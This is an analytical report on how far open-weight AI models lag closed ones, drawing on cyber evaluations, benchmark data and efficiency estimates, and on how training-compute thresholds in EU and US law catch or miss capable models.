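AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the new range of 4 to 7 months is a clear improvement. It used the same 70 tasks for both estimates to keep the comparison fair. However, the earlier results come from internal tests that AISI has not published in full, and the newer ones are based on two models.

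CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Two governments reached this result using largely separate tests, which makes the four-month lag one of the better-supported figures. On CAISI's overall scale, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so its general lag was six months.

AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April. Part of the answer came with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that it could build complete working exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. (They work at Anthropic, which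 competes with Z.ai.)

Epoch's later figure for hacking looks longer because of the date it counts from. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, at a level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, explain that this counts back from October to March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already writing about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Counting to the model's release instead would shorten the gap by nearly two months or more, putting it comfortably within AISI's range.

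### Why one model can have several lags

For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag range from 3.4 months to almost seven. The shortest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, used four tests of "agentic" work, in which a model carries out long tasks such as programming or research with little supervision.

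| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber score, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined overall score, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agentic tests, Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
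| Cyber ranges, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can prepare for a public test. The questions may leak into the training data, or a developer may deliberately train on tasks that closely resemble them. An online analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 separated the nine public ones from the eight private ones. The analysis divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached each step. Across about 110 measurements, the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

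CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the model scored 75%, against 81% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also built a private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a whole command-line tool in another programming language. On that benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

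Hosting and difficulty could also explain the difference between public and private tests. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open-weight models so that the developer never sees the questions. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse, which could inflate the lag on private tests. Hosting can't explain the lag on PortBench, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. A difference in difficulty is harder to rule out. GLM-5.2 and all its closed rivals score 95% or more on the three high-school mathematics competitions in CAISI's assessment, so those tests can no longer separate them. PortBench still separates them, and might do so even if its tasks were public.

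Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the leading Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than American ones do. But in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he calls it naive to credit their scores to this alone and says the models are genuinely strong. He finds them far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and less reliable with long texts. Cloutier and colleagues similarly prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may beat it on their own tests.

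The lag also depends on the type of task, though long tasks don't always produce a long lag. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, calculates a lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open ones can. This lag is much shorter than the one on AISI's cyber ranges. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test based on photographs of IKEA furniture.

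#### Where the count starts and stops

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, made one of the most recent calculations in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He counted the days from when any publicly available closed model first had a score equal to or higher than an open-weight model's to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores came from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed.

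Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. A daily average, such as Epoch's from May 2026, includes the waiting time between releases, while a measurement on the day an open-weight model is released shows the lag at its shortest. Both methods are valid, but comparing a daily average with a release-day figure can suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

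The treatment of ties can matter even more. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January, a clearly better one follows on 1 March, and an open-weight model equals the first on 1 April. Raschka would count 90 days, from the first closed model's release. Epoch's daily method would count 32, from 28 February, the last day when no closed model was better than the open one. The two methods differ in a similar way on Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release, the time since GPT-4o's launch. Epoch, which treats statistically equal models as tied, puts it level with the frontier.

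All these counts start when a closed model is announced or released, but its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic sold to the public. Adding such delays would roughly double some of the lags above. Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Mythos Preview in April, so whether it belongs to the frontier from that date depends on how the frontier is defined. Counting it widens the gap on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21% on that test.

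#### Months and points

A lag in time is also a poor measure of how much better the leading model is. Epoch estimated the average gap for January to May 2026 at eight ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, which seems inconsistent with a lag of four months. Much of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule, under which Epoch ignores an open-weight model's small deficit when measuring the gap in months but not in points.

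A lag of the same number of months can mean a larger gap in ECI points when the frontier advances faster. The highest ECI rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. By early November it had reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The monthly gain was about twice as large in the second period, assuming Epoch has not changed the scale much since May. Open-weight models could stay four months behind during such a period and still fall further behind in capability.

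### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the gap is shrinking. They divide the recent history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the early era, the target was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 3.1 405B beat in July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the current agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

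Three eras are little evidence for this conclusion. The lag nearly halved if it fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, but not if it fell to six, the figure for GPT-5.2, which was the stronger of the two closed models on the tests used. The estimates also measure how long open models took to catch the closed model that began each era, which by then is usually no longer the best. When GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, GPT-5.5 had been out for almost two months.

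Their account may be more useful for the cycle it describes. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and moves ahead, others work out how to copy it, and the gap closes until the next such discovery. This would explain why the gap disappeared on Epoch's index in mid-2024. After GPT-4, OpenAI had put much of its effort into making the model cheaper and faster, so the best closed models were barely improving. The gap reopened when o1-preview appeared.

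A cycle also helps explain why two sources seem to disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since around the start of 2025. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and fell to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. DeepSeek released two important models within four weeks around the time these trends begin. DeepSeek-V3, from late December, was not a reasoning model and only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was ten months old. DeepSeek-R1, from 20 January, was one of the first reasoning models from any developer. The lag is therefore likely to show a downward trend if measured from V3 and an upward one if measured from R1.

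By Raschka's estimate, R1 was 130 days behind at release, further than Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 (71 days), Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 (95) or Kimi K3.1 Pro that November (64). Because Llama came before R1, these figures don't show steady progress. Interconnects called Kimi K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. It credited R1 to DeepSeek's very quick adoption of a new idea, and Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill at improving known methods.

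The answer therefore depends on the period and the test. On Epoch's index, the lag fell from more than a year in early 2023 to nothing in mid-2024. It then reappeared, and from 2025 to May 2026 it stayed at around four months by Epoch's usual rule but grew on the 17 separate benchmarks. AISI measured a shrinking lag in hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. The best Chinese models also narrowed the gap on Artificial Analysis's indexes during 2026. American open-weight models did not keep up with them. Raschka puts the best one, Amazon's Ergo, 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

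The gap may narrow further. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about eleven months, or by the summer of 2027. Small errors in either rate would change that date substantially, and a new discovery by a closed developer could prevent open-weight models from catching up. Mozilla itself finds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

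In *Prediction*, Dborin examined the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index and forecast in the headline that a frontier open-source model would be released on 3 December 2026. Raschka happened to publish his calculation on that day. The best open-weight model scored 337 on the Progress Index, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

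## How developers match the frontier with less compute

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so a developer who reaches it a few months after the leaders can use less. Better methods and data lower the requirement for everyone. Followers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, and any developer can get better results from a finished model by running it longer on each answer.

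### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it improves at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here C0 is the compute needed at the start, t is the number of months since then, and h is the halving time, the number of months in which the requirement drops by half. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put h at about eight months. Take a model that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. By December 2026, 28 months later, a developer could match it with

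10^25 × 2^(−28/8) ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the threshold. The study's 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of roughly 2 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24.

Ho and colleagues worked from the results of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each result showed how well a model predicted the next token in standard collections of text, drawn from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D, and the year of publication Y:

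L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y0))

The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little data. Both shrink over the years, so a model from 2023 should have a lower loss than one from 2018 with the same N and D. The fitted values of a and b show how fast each term shrinks. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates of improvement add up, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months.

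The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from better fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data with even a 10,000-fold saving. They warn that their result is not good evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in this period to more compute and the rest to better methods.

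### Why newer estimates disagree

An eight-month halving time means that the requirement falls 2.8-fold each year. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

Two of the estimates are close to the older figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running benchmarks on open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimates about threefold a year. This figure describes the efficiency of running a model and may not apply to training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimates 3.5-fold. The lowest estimate is in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, where Gundlach held the data and model size fixed.

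Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, by its main statistical method, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. As a check, it also looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, which gives a median of tenfold a year and a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the second method to models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results.

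| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall | Compute in December 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error, pre-training only | 2.8× | 9 × 10^23 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | 8 × 10^23 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 5 × 10^23 |
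| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Benchmark scores | 6× | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | Benchmark scores, including post-training | 16× to 60× | 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^20 |

The last column applies the formula to each rate. The 60-fold rate gives an absurd result of 7 × 10^20 operations, which a single A100 at peak speed could do in under four weeks. MIRI's own forecast for the year ahead was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

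An essay on these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 explains how the direct approach can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall 240-million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI had used its compute inefficiently. Statistical methods avoid this problem but usually assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false and might make the estimated rate several times too high. Benchmarks also bias the estimates, because developers can train for them. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, counting all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

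Even at the lowest rate in the table, a developer in December 2026 could match the August 2024 model with a third of the compute specified by the European threshold. The disagreement over the rate matters less for a fixed compute threshold than for how many developers can afford to match the model.

#### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) doubt that a single halving time exists. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

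They then trained models of several sizes using the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run, and a developer who trains only small models gets little of it. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they can account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and to a better balance between parameters and data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

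As Epoch AI's essay points out, this finding rests on a long extrapolation, from experiments that used at most 10^18 operations to runs of 10^23. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, to which the essay attributes much of the recent progress. Scale dependence is also only a small obstacle for the developers who matter here, because a company that trains with 3 × 10^24 operations is close enough to the leaders in scale to get most of the benefit of any method that works best in large runs. The finding therefore gives more reason to doubt that a laptop will soon train a frontier model than to doubt that a well-funded company can train one with fewer than 10^25 operations.

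### Why the leaders stay ahead

If capability keeps getting cheaper, one might expect the biggest spenders to lose their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't follow. In their model, a developer invests an amount of money i. Hardware prices determine how much compute the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance p the compute yields:

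p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also benefits developers with the largest budgets.

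Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, whose budgets stay constant. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of improvements, the company can after another, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two still can't reach, and these spread in the same order.

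The lead shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them and latecomers can catch up. Where there is no such ceiling, Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider than in their example, because the largest companies raise their spending fastest and keep their best methods secret. Open weights narrow the gap. The example assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, but once the medium-sized company publishes its model's parameters, the individual immediately has Capability X without needing a training budget.

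The model also helps explain how open-weight developers could stay a steady few months behind with much less compute. Suppose that a follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, both developers' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold, and the follower makes up a factor of ten in

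log(10) / log(15) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the lag is seven months. Neither developer gains on the other, since both keep growing at the same rate. Still, most measurements from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months, so followers probably have some advantage that this calculation leaves out.

### Learning from a stronger model

The most likely advantage for developers with less compute is distillation, which helps them more than it helps the leaders, who have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), a newsletter essay, examines how companies can compete when the leaders have ten times their compute. (In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.) They could try to invent better methods faster, but that takes many experiments, which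 also need compute. They could also copy the leaders' ideas, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy ideas too, especially from open models, and whoever copies an idea still needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

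To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never sees the teacher's parameters. The student picks up how the teacher breaks down a problem, writes code or uses tools, and it needs surprisingly little data to do so. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes

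6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

which is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold.

The student must already be a capable model, however, and size limits what it can absorb. The essay compares R1 with four smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
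|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of R1's score on the science questions and the harder mathematics. A developer that tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much the student had learned from its teacher. Broad factual knowledge also transfers poorly. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of recall. To reason well in many settings, a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to spend compute on it.

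In its essay, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. The evidence is thin. The fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. If distillation reduced a tenfold disadvantage to a threefold one, the lag in the calculation above would fall from ten months to about five, or from seven to about three and a half. That is close to the measured lag. The calculation is too crude to be proof, but it suggests that distillation could account for roughly half of the catch-up in time, and general efficiency gains and the follower's growing compute for the rest.

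### The accusations against Moonshot AI

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hundreds of fraudulent accounts had allegedly drawn on Claude's reasoning, programming, data analysis and tool use. If the exchanges averaged 1,200 tokens each, they would total about 4 billion tokens, which was enough to distil R1. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a White House memorandum of 23 April that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale.

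The dispute escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. In *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration continued to support open-weight models in general.

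Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that the dates made this impossible. By Xia's account, in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Fortune (2026) gives some support for the claim about distillation, reporting that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

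Xia's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs, since pre-training a large model takes months. But a last round of tuning on a few billion tokens could fit into two weeks, so the argument is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs only at that stage. The dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models, which Anthropic's February accusation concerned. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Kratsios referred to information held by the US government, while independent researchers complained of a lack of evidence. Some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

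The outcome would barely affect K3's position under the European threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers adds very little compute.

### Compute after pre-training

Developers also improve a model after pre-training through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. This is how models learn to reason at length. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH as models without this training that had used roughly ten times as much compute. It also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14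 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the frontier model GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore probably have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the European and Californian thresholds, so a developer gains no legal advantage by moving compute there from pre-training. The shift makes the total harder for outsiders to check, because they can estimate pre-training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, but few developers publish how much compute they use afterwards.

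Inference compute, by contrast, counts towards neither threshold, the kind of omission that Hooker criticised. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates of how far it can replace training compute. In general, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute, after which most abilities stop improving. In mathematics and programming, however, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute, probably because wrong answers are easy to recognise in these fields. A program either passes its tests or fails, so one success among thousands of attempts is enough.

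These amounts are too expensive for a service that answers millions of ordinary questions a day. They matter more when someone needs only one success, such as a working exploit for a piece of software. With an open-weight model, that person can supply the inference compute themselves, and the developer neither decides nor knows how much they use.

### Which gaps legal drafting can close

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could keep a model below a compute threshold without making it less capable, and propose a legal remedy for each. They wrote when the executive order was still the main US rule, but their reasoning applies to any compute threshold.

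Fine-tuning is the easiest to deal with. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue on general data and call it fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would prevent this but would also burden the many people who make small adjustments to existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for the smallest amount that reliably improves a model overall. Random variation changes the loss by about 1%, so they require an improvement of 2%. In the scaling law they use, loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, which means the developer needs

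0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They round this up to 15% and would count fine-tuning only above that level. The rule would catch disguised pre-training, but hardly any distillation, because a few billion tokens from a strong teacher take far less than 15% of the compute behind a modern model. The AI Act avoids the original problem by counting a developer's own fine-tuning from the start.

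Developers can also use model expansion, adding untrained parameters to a finished model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained, and studies have found that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering Europe's threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^24. This seems workable because a developer knows whether it started from an existing model, though the right reduction depends on the expansion method.

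For distillation and similar ways of reusing a model, they propose that the law could either cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The factor of ten is rough. They base it partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which is not the same as how much compute is saved, and their examples range from 60% less compute to 50 times less. Both the EU and New York have since moved in the opposite direction.

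Either remedy would also require a regulator to know that distillation took place. Finding out is straightforward when a company distils its own larger model, even an unreleased one, but much harder when the teacher is a competitor's closed model and the developer denies having used it, as in the dispute over Kimi K3.

Pistillo and Villalobos are least confident about their proposal for inference, which is to convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per token. If its developer had it use 10^14 instead, it would be regulated as if it had been trained with 10^26. They concede that this would be hard to enforce, especially for mathematics and programming, where the large savings would bring hundreds of much smaller models within reach of the threshold. Open-weight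 models pose a more basic difficulty, because each user chooses how much inference compute to use after downloading the model, so the developer has no fixed level to report.

None of the four remedies applies to ordinary progress in algorithms and data. If a developer needs less compute because it has found a better way to train, its reported total is correct and it isn't exploiting a gap in the definition of training compute. A regulator would have to change the threshold or use another test to cover its model.

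## Which models the legal lines catch and miss

Epoch AI's May 2026 dataset has training compute estimates and capability scores for dozens of models, which makes it possible to check how often capable models stay below the legal thresholds. The table below lists thirteen of them, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch grades each compute estimate as confident, likely or speculative.

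| Model | Released | Access | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 (likely) | 126.0 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open-weight | 3.8 × 10^25 (confident) | 129.1 | Above | Below |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open-weight, non-commercial | 2.1 × 10^25 (likely) | 127.6 | Above | Below |
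| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open-weight | 3.3 × 10^24 (confident) | 133.1 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open-weight | 3.5 × 10^24 (confident) | 139.9 | Below | Below |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 (likely) | 139.2 | Above | Above |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 (likely) | 137.7 | Above | Above |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 | Above | Above |
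| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | Open-weight | 4.8 × 10^24 (likely) | 145.8 | Below | Below |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open-weight | 4.9 × 10^24 (confident) | 140.8 | Below | Below |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 | Above | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | 148.2 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open-weight | 9.7 × 10^24 (likely) | No score | Below, by 3% | Below |

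The two open-weight models above the European line, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, have the lowest scores of the open-weight models in the table. They are also the oldest, which probably explains most of the difference, since later developers needed less compute to do better. No open-weight model in the table reaches even half of the American threshold. Three closed models cross it, but GPT-5, which has the highest score, does not.

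Epoch has no training compute estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and most of the other closed models that led the field after GPT-5. Training each of them probably took more than 10^25 operations, but their developers don't publish enough for outsiders to check. Any comparison of training compute between open-weight and closed models therefore has to use closed models from 2025 or earlier.

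### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Less than six months later, on 27 January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two scores are 145 to 155 and 146 to 158, so on this index the models are close to a tie.

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 further. *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the original model, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on its successor, adds about 15 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, that makes

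6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with Epoch's figure of 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. The calculation leaves out the tuning after pre-training. If tuning took a fifth of Kimi K2.5's total compute, the share that Erben and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 7.3 × 10^24, or a ninth of GPT-5's.

These ratios are rough because Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. It is much more certain which side of the European line each model falls on. GPT-5 would be below it only if Epoch's estimate were more than six times too high, and Kimi K2.5 would be above it only if tuning made up over 40% of its total training compute. So the AI Act presumes that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but doesn't presume the same of Kimi K2.5, which has nearly equal capability and which anyone can download.

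GPT-4's training compute is above the European line, and the model scores 126. Kimi K2.5 used 28% as much compute but scores 22 points higher, a gap almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The index may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. If its real lag was ten months, the longest estimate from private tests, it would be level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145, which is still 19 points above GPT-4.

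### Similar scores with a hundredth of the compute

The mismatches at the American threshold are even larger. DeepSeek-R1 scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used about a hundred times as much compute. GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok 3, used even more compute and scores lower than both. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came within two points of Grok 4, again with about a hundredth of the compute.

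These are extreme pairs. xAI probably used its compute inefficiently, and OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length, as DeepSeek had done with R1. But a regulator doesn't know in advance which developers are inefficient. A regulator using a threshold of 10^26 in early 2025 to decide which models to examine would have picked Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 and left out R1.

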